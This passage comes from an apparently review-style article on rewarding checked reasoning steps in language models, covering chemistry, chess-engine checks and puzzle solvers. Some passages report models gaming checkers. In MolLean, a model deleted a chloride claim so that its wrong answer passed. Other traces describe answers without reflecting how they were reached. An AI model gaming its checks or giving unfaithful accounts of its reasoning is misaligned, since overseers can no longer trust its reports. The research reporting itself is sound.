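The 4.3% probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the checker that measured it also supplied the training reward. The model would not be penalised for false claims in wording that the checker doesn't recognise. The experiment was also a single run, which Li and colleagues call a proof of concept. More importantly, they did not continue answer-only training on the same 80,000 examples for comparison. Performance held steady relative to the old Chem-R, but it is unclear whether the extra training would have raised it if the reward had depended on answers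 alone. They also did not test the terms of the reward separately, so the gate on correct answers may or may not have caused the improvement.

### Answers that hardly depend on the claims

Li and colleagues also tested whether the functional-group claims affect the answer. They took correct responses, replaced the group names in the trace with wrong ones, and had the model write its answer again. Across three models (Chem-R, Chem-R-Faithful and ChemDFM-R) and two groups of tasks, this made 1–11% of the answers wrong. Making the same kind of change in the question made 16–78% wrong. For Chem-R on translation and retrosynthesis tasks, wrong names in the trace made 7% of answers wrong, while harmless synonyms made 2.3% wrong, so the false content accounted for only about 5 points.

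The trace as a whole mattered more. Swapping in the trace for a different molecule changed about 30% of Chem-R's correct answers. Part of what the model uses seems to be the fragments of SMILES that it drafts on the way to an answer. Li and colleagues replaced these drafts with valid but wrong structures, leaving the prose alone, and compared the damage with that from wrong group names in the same responses:

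| Change to the trace | Chem-R: answers spoiled | Chem-R-Faithful: answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functional-group names | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Wrong drafted structure | 11.4% | 31.9% |

The effect was similar without the traces that already contained the complete answer, so the drafts were not merely early copies of the answer. ChemDFM-R rarely drafts structures, and its answers seem to depend on other cues, such as names and positions.

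Training made the functional-group claims much more accurate, but the second column suggests that the answers depend on them even less than before. The comparison between columns is loose because each model's figures come from its own correct responses. Chem-R-Faithful also wrote its complete answer somewhere in the trace more often, in 22% of responses compared with 14%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut, settling on a structure early and then naming groups that fit it. If so, the reward has taught the model to describe its answer accurately rather than to reason towards it.

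Accurate captions still have some value. A chemist may treat the presence of an ester as support for the answer, so an invented ester could mislead them. Li and colleagues raise this risk but did not test it with chemists. Accurate captions can also mislead, because claims can pass the check by matching the model's own wrong prediction. A wrong molecule with an accurate description may look better supported than one whose description has obvious mistakes. The case for this kind of training is therefore more about readability than better answers, and a trace that passes the check is poor evidence that the answer is right.

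Checking steps could still work in chemistry. These results suggest that Li and colleagues checked the part of the trace that was easiest to check, while the model worked out more of the answer in the drafts. An obvious next experiment would be to reward drafted fragments that belong to the correct molecule.

### Checking the structures themselves

Reaction mechanisms come close to that experiment. A mechanism is the series of intermediate molecules through which starting materials turn into products, so the structures of those molecules are the reasoning steps. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang et al., 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out these structures. The model was first trained to imitate 3,650 rationales written by Google's Gemini, which had been given the true pathway and told to phrase everything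 as a prediction.

Imitation alone made the model worse at producing exactly the right pathway. The model reached 59% of the key intermediates but wrote too many steps. Dang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, scoring each step 1 if its product matched the true intermediate, 0.1 if the product was only a valid molecule, and 0 otherwise. The reward was the average step score, with penalties for bad formatting.

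The test problems came from a Japanese workbook on reaction mechanisms. On the easiest set, which has 78 problems, the share of fully correct pathways rose from 6.9% in the original model to 8.3%, a gain of about one problem. On the two harder sets the share fell, from 3.8% to 2.8% and from 0.9% to zero. The model did better when it was also given the final product and had to find only the steps between, although it had not been trained on this kind of question. It then solved eight problems in the easiest set (10.3%), compared with one for the original model.

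Even this gain is hard to interpret. Dang and colleagues did not test a reward for the final product alone. And because their reward compares steps by position, one extra intermediate can misalign every step after it. The model may therefore have learned how finely to divide a mechanism as much as how the chemistry works.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ChemPRM*, apply a similar idea to retrosynthesis. They break each prediction into a series of chemically meaningful intermediate states, train the model to imitate annotations of those states, and also reward it for getting them right. On USPTO-50k, a standard collection of reactions, they report accuracy competitive with the best existing methods, along with better interpretability and robustness. The result covers one task on one benchmark, and competitive accuracy does not show that the step reward improved performance.

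Templates can also expose the states that matter. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChemCoTBench-V2, a test with 5,620 questions in 18 tasks, and it requires models to fill in a template as they reason. Each step has a fixed name, a short explanation and a field that a program can read, such as a ring count, a reaction type or the structure of a product. Some checks use only chemical rules, such as whether a structure is valid or atoms have gone missing, while others compare the field with a reference trace.

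Eight large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both since superseded), filled in the form easily but often incorrectly. When asked whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule, they were right 86.9% of the time on average, but only 29.9% of their traces matched the reference at every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most right answers, at 96.7%, and Gemini had the most matching traces, at 61.0%. When the models ranked reaction conditions from best to worst, the gap between the two kinds of check was even larger, with 99.4% of traces passing the chemistry-only checks and 11.6% matching the reference.

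Some of those mismatches may be legitimate alternatives. Two language models that were given the correct answer wrote the reference traces, and Guo and colleagues say that a match shows agreement with the benchmark, not that other reasoning is wrong. The scoring is also strict, because one mismatch fails the whole trace.

ChemCoTBench-V2 tests models rather than training them, but one of its results bears on what to reward. Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the same questions with and without the template. The template raised the average success rate at improving molecules from 15.9% to 31.5% and accuracy at recognising equivalent SMILES strings from 63.7% to 86.3%, but ring counting got slightly worse. Making a model write down intermediate states can therefore improve its answers without training, at least where later steps build on those states. Naming functional groups in passing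 seems to help much less.

In *MolLean*, Li and Bian (2026), who had both worked on Chem-R-Faithful, apply the checks when the model is used instead of during training. The model writes a series of operations on a molecule, a program carries out those that pass its checks, and the final molecule is the answer. (The section on obstacles discusses this way of tying answers to checked steps.) They tested the system with Qwen3.6-27B on the same 3,300 descriptions that Li and colleagues had used. With up to eight chances to revise a rejected trace, the model got 33.1% right, compared with 18.1% when it reasoned in ordinary prose.

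Yet 79.0% of the traces passed every check, so most of the valid traces led to the wrong molecule. A program can confirm that a molecule has the 25 carbons stated in the trace, but not that the model identified the right requirements from the written description. In one failure, the model first proposed the correct salt, but the program rejected it because its parts were not connected. The model then removed both the chloride and the claim about how much chloride there should be, and the new trace passed with the wrong answer.

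### Distilled rationales and unfamiliar tasks

In chemistry, models can imitate rationales that have been checked. Wang and colleagues designed rationales around checkable intermediate results, generated them with GPT-5, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. To count atoms, for instance, the rationale lists the atoms and tallies each kind before adding them up. They reviewed the rationales by hand and removed faulty ones.

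Adding these rationales to training on answers alone raised accuracy at counting atoms from 16.4% to 42.4% and at counting bonds from 11.2% to 49.0%. The average error in predicted molecular weight fell from 35.7 to 14.0. The version with rationales also received more training, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result fits the pattern from the templates, since the final count depends on the tally. *MolReasoner* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the more common method of training a model to imitate about 42,000 rationales from GPT-4o and then rewarding its answers. The reward for generated molecules counts functional groups in the final molecule, not in the trace.

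Hardly any of this work tests transfer to new kinds of task. Li and colleagues trained Chem-R-Faithful on 20,000 examples from each of four task families and tested it on different questions from the same four, so their experiment doesn't test transfer. Wang and colleagues tested their model on four biological activity tests absent from its training. With no examples in the prompt, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where guessing would score about 0.5. With four examples, it scored between 0.57 and 0.66, slightly ahead of a rival method that looks up similar molecules. They did not run these tests on the version trained without rationales, so the gain could come from the rationales or from the large amount of earlier training on plain answers.

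## Chess: checking move analysis against an engine

A graph search can confirm that a molecule contains an ester, but not that the ester matters. Chess engines can check more than this because they estimate how good each move is and which moves are likely to follow. Kim and colleagues used these estimates to reward a model for its written analysis of a position as well as for the move it chose. The analysis became more accurate, and the model's moves depended on it more. But the model found the best move hardly more often than one rewarded for the move alone. Other groups obtained strong play, or analysis that fits the chosen move, by changing the training data instead.

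### What an engine can test

A chess engine searches through possible continuations and estimates which side stands better. Stockfish, the open-source engine behind most of the studies in this section, ranks the available moves, evaluates the position after each one, and lists the best play it expects from both sides. Chess programmers call this expected line the *principal variation*. The evaluation is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +320 means an advantage worth about 3.2 pawns. Kim and colleagues convert it to a win rate with a formula from the chess site Lichess, which simplifies to

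win rate (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An even position gives 50%, a one-pawn advantage 59%, and a five-pawn advantage 86%.

Engine evaluations are estimates, since no engine can search chess to the end and a deeper search sometimes changes them. But engines are now so much stronger than people that Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, say the results of a long search can be treated as an oracle.

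A program can check many claims about a move using only the rules of chess. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. A program can look up where the queen now stands and which squares it attacks. The first claim is true, but the other two are false because the queen doesn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

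No program can verify whether a plan is instructive or whether a comment identifies the point of a position. Hebbar and colleagues leave purely strategic claims out of their accuracy score and instead count how many of human experts' ideas appear in a model's commentary. Giving GPT-5.4 access to an engine and other chess tools cut its rate of false claims from 22.0% to 9.2%, but its coverage of the experts' ideas stayed at about 44%. Rewarding true claims may likewise make commentary more accurate without making it more insightful.

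### How the reward works

Kim and colleagues first generated 10,000 synthetic rationales from positions that Stockfish had already analysed. For each of the engine's top three moves, each rationale lists whether the move captures something, gives check or forces mate, how many pawns ahead the player would be, the win rate, and the expected continuation. It ends with the best move. They then trained the model to imitate these rationales until it reliably wrote in the same format, so that a program could find each claim by matching text patterns.

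During reinforcement learning, the checker compares the claims with engine results that the researchers computed in advance. Storing the results kept the checks cheap, adding only about 3% to the time per training step. Claims about captures and checks are simply right or wrong. Numerical claims can earn partial credit:

score = 1 − (d − δ) / (Δ − δ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The distance between the model's number and the engine's is d. An answer loses no credit if d is at most δ and scores zero if d is Δ or more. For win rates, δ is 0.1 percentage points and Δ is 10. For the pawn advantage, δ is 0.1 pawns and Δ is 3, and the model also scores zero if it has the wrong side ahead. In the continuation, the next four moves are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and credit stops at the first mismatch.

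The following example adapts a sample from the paper in which Black considers capturing a pawn on f4 with a rook. The numbers and mistakes are invented.

| Claim in the trace | What the checker finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rxf4 captures the pawn on f4 | Correct | 1 |
| Black is ahead by 2.70 pawns | The engine gives 3.20 | 0.86 |
| Black's win rate is 73.0% | The engine gives 76.5% | 0.66 |
| White replies Qxf4, then Black moves the other rook | The reply is right, the next move is wrong | 0.40 |
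| Rxf4 is the best move | It has the highest win rate stated in the trace | 1 |

With equal weights, and leaving out check and mate, the step score is 0.78. The last row is the only one that doesn't use the engine. It tests whether the model chose the move it rated best in its own analysis, so a model that gives wrong win rates can still pass. Kim and colleagues call this logic consistency.

The total reward follows the formula in the first section, with seven kinds of claim and λ set to 1. The answer reward comes from a separate 270-million-parameter network trained to predict the probability of winning after a given move. A good second choice therefore receives nearly as much reward as the best move.

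The weights can change during training. For each kind of claim k, Kim and colleagues keep a running average μ_k of recent scores and set its weight w_k by the rule

w_k proportional to e^((1 − μ_k)/T)

With T set to 1, a kind of claim that averages 0.05 gets about 2.5 times the weight of one that averages 0.95. A minimum weight ensures that every kind of claim still counts in training. The model soon learned to recognise checks, so their weight fell from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. The weight on continuations, the hardest part, rose to 0.24.

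This refinement made little difference in models that had imitated 10,000 rationales. In models that had imitated a million, it reduced the average win-rate error from 22.0 percentage points with fixed weights to 18.7.

### Better analysis, similar moves

The reinforcement learning used 50,000 Lichess puzzles, tactical positions in which one move is clearly best. Kim and colleagues tested the models on held-out puzzles with an average of 27 legal moves. The Elo column gives estimated playing strength on the usual chess rating scale.

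| Model and training | Best move found | Elo | Win-rate error | Continuation overlap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 0.212 | 1160 | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.961 |
| + answer-only reward | 0.534 | 1670 | 0.452 | 0.183 | 0.721 |
| + answer and step rewards | 0.536 | 1706 | 0.218 | 0.376 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation | 0.215 | 996 | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.978 |
| + answer-only reward | 0.541 | 1670 | 0.732 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
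| + answer and step rewards | 0.545 | 1744 | 0.286 | 0.362 | 0.985 |

Rewarding only the answer more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis worse. Step rewards preserved that accuracy and made the analysis better than it had been after imitation. Their gains of 0.002 and 0.004 in the choice of move are too small to mean much. The ratings rose by 36 and 74 points, which may indicate slightly better play, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had almost the same rating with step rewards (1662) as without them (1663).

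The decline under answer-only reward comes partly from missing claims rather than bad reasoning. The error measure counts an omitted win rate as wrong by 100 percentage points, and Kim and colleagues observed that models trained this way often left out win rates, which no longer earned reward. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the error reached 1.0 and consistency fell to zero, so the model had probably stopped stating win rates altogether. Yet its continuations matched the engine slightly better than after imitation, with an overlap of 0.321 compared with 0.297. Answer-only models also made real errors. In one position, a model announced a forced mate in 10 with a win rate above 99.99%, but no such mate existed.

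Even with step rewards, the analysis was unreliable. Qwen3-8B's win-rate estimates were off by an average of 22 percentage points. It also failed to describe 38% of captures correctly, even though captures are visible on the board. The continuations, which come closest to showing that a model can look ahead, improved only a little.

Kim and colleagues also compared the step-rewarded models with models that skipped imitation and learned from answers alone. The answer-only models write free prose that the checker can't read, so language models judged the traces. At equal accuracy, the judges gave Qwen3-8B's traces 3.42 out of 5 when it was trained with step rewards and 2.58 when it learned from answers alone.

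These scores may be unreliable because the judging method comes from an earlier system that, as Hebbar and colleagues found, gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were false. (Three of the researchers worked on both papers.) However, Kim and colleagues gave their judges more engine analysis, and one judge's ratings agreed fairly well with a human's on 50 traces. When they rewarded the model with a judge's ratings instead of engine checks, the resulting traces scored lower and often rambled, perhaps because the judge rated displays of self-questioning as careful thought.

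### Why the moves followed the analysis

In chess, final moves depended more on the written reasoning than answers did in chemistry, where a model learned to name functional groups correctly but hardly used them in its answers. When Kim and colleagues altered the order of the win rates in a trace, the model trained with step rewards changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the answer-only model. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the two models changed 83.6% and 57.8% of their final moves, respectively.

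The consistency score probably explains much of this, since it rewards the model for choosing the move with the highest stated win rate. The chemistry reward did not link the answer to the functional groups in this way. Checking steps may therefore not be enough on its own to make a model use its analysis.

The GSM8K experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, whose main results appear in the first section, supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two step scores:

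| Step score used | Accuracy | True equations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer-only reward) | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
| Agreement between answer and trace only | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Both | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Rewarding only agreement between the answer and the trace's conclusion produced most of the improvement in arithmetic, even though nothing checked the equations. This is plausibly because the answer can be right and match the trace only if the trace reaches the right number, and traces with false equations seldom do. On problems like these, rewarding agreement may be a simpler substitute for checking every step. It would work less well where a model can easily reach a right conclusion through false claims, as in chemistry.

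None of these results shows transfer to a different task. Like the GSM8K problems, the chess test positions were new but came from the same collection as the training positions. The closest thing to a change of task was a change of prompt. When the prompt allowed completely free-form reasoning, accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.494 with step rewards and from 0.518 to 0.477 without them. Kim and colleagues write that step rewards made the drop smaller, but by these figures it was slightly larger, at 4.8 percentage points compared with 4.1. The same was true of a milder change to the prompt. Step rewards therefore did not make the model more robust to these changes, although it remained more accurate with every prompt.

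### Imitating lines of play

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tried to improve a chess model's reasoning by changing the data it imitates before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly on one of two kinds of data that Stockfish can supply in bulk. One kind gives only the best move in a position, while the other gives the best line, four to six moves counting both sides, followed by the resulting change in evaluation. Neither kind contains prose, but the researchers mixed in smaller amounts of other data, including written reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning on four chess tasks, with rewards that depended only on the answers.

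A language model rated the traces from 1 to 10 on how effective and efficient the reasoning was and on how well it fitted the chosen move. The researchers call this fit "faithfulness", but it is weaker than faithfulness as defined in the first section, because a trace can fit the answer without reporting how the model reached it. The ratings were not meant to measure whether the reasoning was true, so the researchers separately measured how many of the moves mentioned in the traces were legal.

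| Main data imitated | Move quality after reinforcement learning | Reasoning rating before → after | Legal moves in traces before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 0.82 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 48% → 83% |
| Best lines | 0.75 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 48% → 88% |
| Best moves, then best lines | 0.83 | 5.1 → 4.8 | 47% → 90% |

Move quality is the average rank of the model's legal moves, where 1 is the best available and 0 the worst. The model trained on best moves played well, but its traces were inconsistent with its answers. In one case it discussed its king and rooks and then moved a pawn it had never mentioned. Training on best lines largely prevented this. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that predicting whole lines teaches a model how positions develop, which it can then describe, while predicting single moves teaches it to choose good moves but not to explain them.

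A model's analysis can therefore stay consistent with its moves without step rewards, at least by a judge's rating. This seems to require a fair amount of data. In smaller runs with a quarter of the training text, the average rating after imitating best lines alone fell from 4.2 to 2.4, almost as low as after imitating best moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested only one base model.

The last column of the table is further evidence that answer-only reward doesn't always make traces less accurate. After reinforcement learning, all three models' traces contained far fewer illegal moves, although the reward didn't depend on the trace. But naming a legal move is easier than giving a correct win rate.

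This study also includes a small test of transfer on 600 checkmate puzzles with unusual arrangements of pieces, a type of puzzle not used in the reinforcement learning. The model trained on best moves went from 7.0% correct before reinforcement learning to 5.3% after it, while the one trained on best lines went from 8.3% to 8.5%. A model trained on both kinds of data, and twice as much of it, went from 10.7% to 14.8%. These scores are low compared with the 78.3% of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, but they suggest that what a model first learns to imitate can affect how well its later training transfers.

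True rationales were not enough by themselves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also used a program to turn Stockfish's search into sentences describing the moves considered, the replies and the reasons for rejecting bad lines. Every statement agreed with the engine, yet in the small runs, a model that imitated this text reached a move quality of 0.53 after reinforcement learning, while one trained on best moves alone reached 0.71. The researchers blame the stock phrases. In a separate test, a small model trained on the text learned to predict 71% of its tokens with near certainty, compared with 29% for best moves, so it could learn little more about chess from most of the text. Kabra's correct but templated rationales for word problems also transferred poorly.

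### Explanations written from engine lines

A model can also learn from engine analysis through more natural explanations. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced *master distillation*, in which Stockfish finds the winning line in a puzzle and Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes an explanation that leads to it. Gemini is prompted to reason as if it had not been given the solution. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to imitate about 39,000 of these explanations, then trained further with a reward of 1 for the right first move and 0 for any other.

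The model solved almost no puzzles before training, 40.9% after imitation, and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. It ended up outperforming Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote its rationales but solved only 40.8% of the puzzles itself. This was possible because the solutions came from Stockfish. In trials with 8,000 examples, accuracy was 20.1% with the full prompt and 16.3% without the instruction to pretend not to know the solution.

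Tang and colleagues found that a simple reward worked best. Giving half credit to a move with the right starting or destination square lowered accuracy to 39.3%, below its level after imitation. But in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), rewarding only an exact match with the engine's top move made training collapse, and the researchers switched to partial credit for the engine's second and third choices. The results may differ because puzzles have one clearly best move, while ordinary games, which the second project used, often have several good ones. Sharing a square with the right move is also a poor indicator of whether a move is good.

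Reinforcement learning did not help Tang's model on the hardest puzzles, where its score fell from 26 correct out of 100 to 22. Tang and colleagues suspect that the traces fail to capture the real logic of difficult positions, so rewarding the answer reinforces poor reasoning. Step rewards are supposed to fix this kind of problem. However, Tang and colleagues did not check the claims in the traces, so their explanation remains a guess.

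The strongest model in these studies learned entirely by imitation, but an engine selected what it imitated. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to a chess network that already plays at a very high level. The combined model, QUEEN, explains the positions that follow its three most promising moves, and another language model merges these explanations into one for the current position. Stockfish compares the new expected line with the old one at the first move where they differ, and discards the explanation if the new move is worse. QUEEN then learns to imitate the remaining explanations.

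Seven rounds of this training raised the model's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201. Much of this strength comes from the built-in chess network. When the researchers removed the network and trained only the first version, the model lost every game.

The filter checks moves but not prose, and the results reflect this. QUEEN wrote more error-free expected lines than any of its rivals. But a language model rated its use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written QUEEN's first training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that invented tactical themes can pass from one round to the next.

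### Whether step rewards are needed

Strong play clearly doesn't require explanations in words, and a trace can improve with training without them if it consists of moves the model can use. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, to write out several possible lines of play, without words, before choosing one. Rewarding only the final answer improved the moves in these traces for both the player and the predicted opponent, and the models more often chose the best candidate they had considered. However, the lines did not extend further ahead, and the models still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

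This fits the earlier suggestion that answer-only reward improves the parts of a trace that a model needs. Shen's models choose from the lines they have written, whereas Kim's could find good moves without stating a win rate. Step rewards seem most useful for claims like win rates, which the model doesn't need but a reader may want to be accurate.

These studies don't show how large that benefit is, because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared numbers with an engine's, while Dionisopoulos and colleagues asked a judge whether the trace fitted the move. Nobody has trained a model on best lines and then compared answer-only reward with step rewards, using the same engine checks for both.

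## Puzzle games: checking each move with a solver

Kim and colleagues used a chess engine to check what a model wrote about its moves. For many puzzles, a program can work out the best moves and check whether the model plays one of them. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, used this kind of check to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It played better than a model rewarded only for winning, and it improved slightly on questions and tasks unrelated to the games. The solver checked only the model's moves, so these experiments don't test the effect of checking its written claims.

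The paper's first version, from May 2026, and its revision, from October 2026, use different games and test settings, so scores cannot be compared between the two.

### How the solvers score a move

The October version uses Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. At each turn the model receives the current board, may write some reasoning, and ends with one action in a fixed format. A solver finds the best actions in that position. The model earns +1 for choosing one of these, 0 for any other legal action, and −1 for an illegal or unreadable one.

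In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled room. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The solver searches all positions one move away, then two moves away, and so on until it finds a shortest solution. The best moves are those that begin a shortest solution.

Each Sudoku puzzle has a single solution, and the solver uses the puzzle's constraints to check whether a digit belongs in its cell. A wrong digit makes the puzzle impossible to finish, even if it doesn't visibly break a rule.

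Minesweeper involves uncertainty. The player reveals cells while avoiding hidden mines, and each revealed number gives the count of mines in the surrounding cells. The solver considers every arrangement of mines that fits the numbers and calculates

P(mine in a cell) = arrangements with a mine in that cell / all arrangements that fit

Suppose a board of nine cells contains two mines, and the player has revealed two corners:

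| 1 | A | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B | C | D |
| E | F | G |

The left-hand 1 touches A, B and C, and the right-hand 1 touches A, C and D. A single mine in A or C would satisfy both numbers, leaving the second mine in E, F or G, which gives six arrangements. The only other possibility is that B and D are both mines. Counting how many of the seven arrangements have a mine in each cell gives probabilities of 3/7 each for A and C, 2/7 each for E, F and G in the bottom row, and 1/7 each for B and D.

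The solver therefore gives +1 for revealing B or D. It also accepts flagging a cell that must contain a mine, but this board has none. Revealing C earns 0 even if C is safe, and revealing B earns +1 even in the one case in seven where it ends the game. A reward for winning would not separate good judgement from luck in either case. However, the solver measures only the risk of the next move. A slightly riskier cell might sometimes reveal more useful information and give a better chance of winning the game.

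### Four responses to the same position

For each position, the model writes four responses. Suppose that on the board above, the first three reveal B, D and E, and the fourth attempts an illegal move. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25, and subtracting it gives advantages of 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The training program then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. It picks one of the best-scoring responses at random, here B or D, plays that move, and samples four responses to the new position. If all four responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that position, but the game continues.

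The May version instead compared moves made on the same turn in different attempts at a puzzle. The attempts might have reached very different boards by that turn, so a model could look worse just because its board was harder. Sampling four responses to the same board removes this problem.

Scoring single moves can help in long games. If a model fills each of 40 blanks in a Sudoku correctly 90% of the time and can't undo mistakes, it completes only about 1.5% of puzzles. With eight full attempts per puzzle, 89% of groups would contain no success and so give answer-only GRPO no training signal. The solver can still be used to reward the many correct digits in a failed attempt.

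Each move gets credit only for itself, with no extra reward for winning, so the method treats every move as a separate question with its own answer key. Within a turn, this is answer-only reward, so it reinforces false reasoning that happens to end in a good move, like the false lines of trace B in the pens problem. The earlier doubts about what answer-only reward does to traces apply here too, although the reasoning behind a single move is shorter, and errors in it may be more likely to affect the move.

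The method also partly resembles imitation. Yuan and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the first update is the same as raising the log-probability of the sampled actions that the solver approves. But the model trains on positions reached through its own moves, and it writes its own reasoning. A model that copies a solver's games sees only the positions that a perfect player reaches, which may leave it unprepared for the consequences of its own mistakes.

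### Estimating the value of a step without a solver

Another way to score a step is to measure how much it changes the model's own success rate. In *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), the model finishes a problem several times from just before a step and several times from just after it. If 3 of 9 continuations succeed from the earlier point and 8 of 9 from the later one, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 3/9, or about 0.56. The older PPO method makes such estimates with a trained network, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that for most of training this network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

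VinePPO outperformed PPO and GRPO on school and competition mathematics, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The extra continuations made each update take up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer updates, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in less time. Accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

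These estimates measure whether a step helps this particular model succeed, not whether the step is correct. When the model almost always fails from both points, correct and wrong steps both score about zero.

The May version of the puzzle study included a baseline of this kind. It used 100 quick continuations per position, with the model's extended reasoning switched off to save time. This version also replaced Sokoban with tic-tac-toe, where the solver estimated the best move from 10,000 simulations. The tic-tac-toe scores below are average results against a strong opponent when moving first and second, and the best possible score is 0. The other columns give the percentage of games solved.

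| Reward | Tic-tac-toe | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −0.31 / −0.35 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Winning only | −0.18 / −0.21 | 48.4 | 3.9 |
| Estimated from continuations | −0.11 / −0.20 | 34.7 | 2.3 |
| Solver | −0.09 / −0.11 | 56.3 | 10.4 |

The solver reward gave the best results in every column. Its lead was small when the model moved first in tic-tac-toe and clearer in Sudoku. Even the best model solved only about a tenth of the small, 5×5 Minesweeper boards.

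In Sudoku, estimating values from continuations performed worse than rewarding only wins. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimates. The weakness described above may also have contributed, because a model that rarely finishes puzzles with extended reasoning would finish even fewer without it.

Solvers also take far less time than extra continuations. In the October version, the search took about 98 milliseconds per Sokoban move, and the Sudoku and Minesweeper solvers took less than half a millisecond. Even the Sokoban search added only about a second to each training update.

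### From puzzles to other tasks

The October version tests transfer by adding games to mathematics training and averaging scores on seven general benchmarks. Four are in mathematics, and the other three cover graduate-level science, varied reasoning puzzles and academic subjects.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | 49.34 |
| Mathematics and games, rewarded for winning | 51.32 |
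| Mathematics and games, rewarded by solvers | 52.75 |

Adding the games raised the score by 1.98 points when the model was rewarded only for winning, and solver rewards added another 1.43. More than half of the improvement therefore came from playing the games without solver rewards. This fits Kabra and colleagues' results, in which models transferred from invented questions to real ones without any step rewards.

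The May version trained models on one game at a time, without mathematics. Solver rewards raised the average on the same seven benchmarks from 60.92 to between 62.16 and 62.59, while rewarding only wins gave at most 61.45. Training on Sudoku raised accuracy on the science questions from 43.1% to 50.2%, which accounts for about 70% of that model's average gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that eliminating digits resembles eliminating wrong options in a multiple-choice question. On the two competition mathematics tests, which have 30 problems each, the gains were worth at most one problem.

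That version also tested the models on ALFWorld, where a model carries out household chores through text commands, and WebShop, where it must find and buy a product that meets a customer's requirements. Before training, the model completed 24.2% of the ALFWorld chores. After training with solver rewards, it completed 25.6% to 28.6%, depending on the game it had trained on, and after training with rewards for winning, it completed 24.9% to 26.2%. These scores vary by two or three points from one evaluation to the next. On WebShop, the model bought exactly the right product in about 7 of 500 cases before training and in 9 to 11 after training with solver rewards. A score that gives partial credit rose more clearly, from 27.4 to as much as 34.3.

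Differences of this size could come from chance variation between training runs. The error ranges in the paper cover repeated tests of one trained model, and Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the training. They also did not match the total amount of computation between methods. In the October version, both methods generated 256 responses to opening positions in each update, but the amount of computation they used diverged as the games went on.

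Training with solver rewards also differs from answer-only GRPO in more than the reward. Each game continues from the best of four responses, so the model practises on later positions it might seldom reach by itself, whereas answer-only GRPO plays out every attempt, including its mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from this practice rather than from rewarding each move. A control could let the solver choose which response to continue from but still reward only wins.

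### Repeated training runs in a second study

A separate team provides stronger evidence, because it repeated each training run three times and kept a close match between its method and the baseline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Sokoban, Minesweeper or Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way of a trapped car. Their solver calculates N, the number of moves still needed to win, and scores a move by how much it reduces this number:

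move score = N before the move − N after it

In Sokoban or Rush Hour, a best move scores 1, a wasted move scores 0, and a move in the wrong direction scores below 0. If a move makes the puzzle unsolvable, N, the number of moves still needed, becomes infinite, so the researchers set the score to minus the number needed before that move. They compress large values so that such moves don't dominate training, then add the result, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual advantage for winning.

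The baseline was DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, with the same reward for winning but no solver score. All figures are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over the three training games.

| Test | Before training | Winning only | Winning and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 16.6 | 44.7 | 62.1 |
| Harder puzzles | 5.9 | 18.7 | 28.4 |
| ALFWorld | 30.2 | 30.4 | 37.9 |
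| WebShop | 18.8 | 16.6 | 22.7 |

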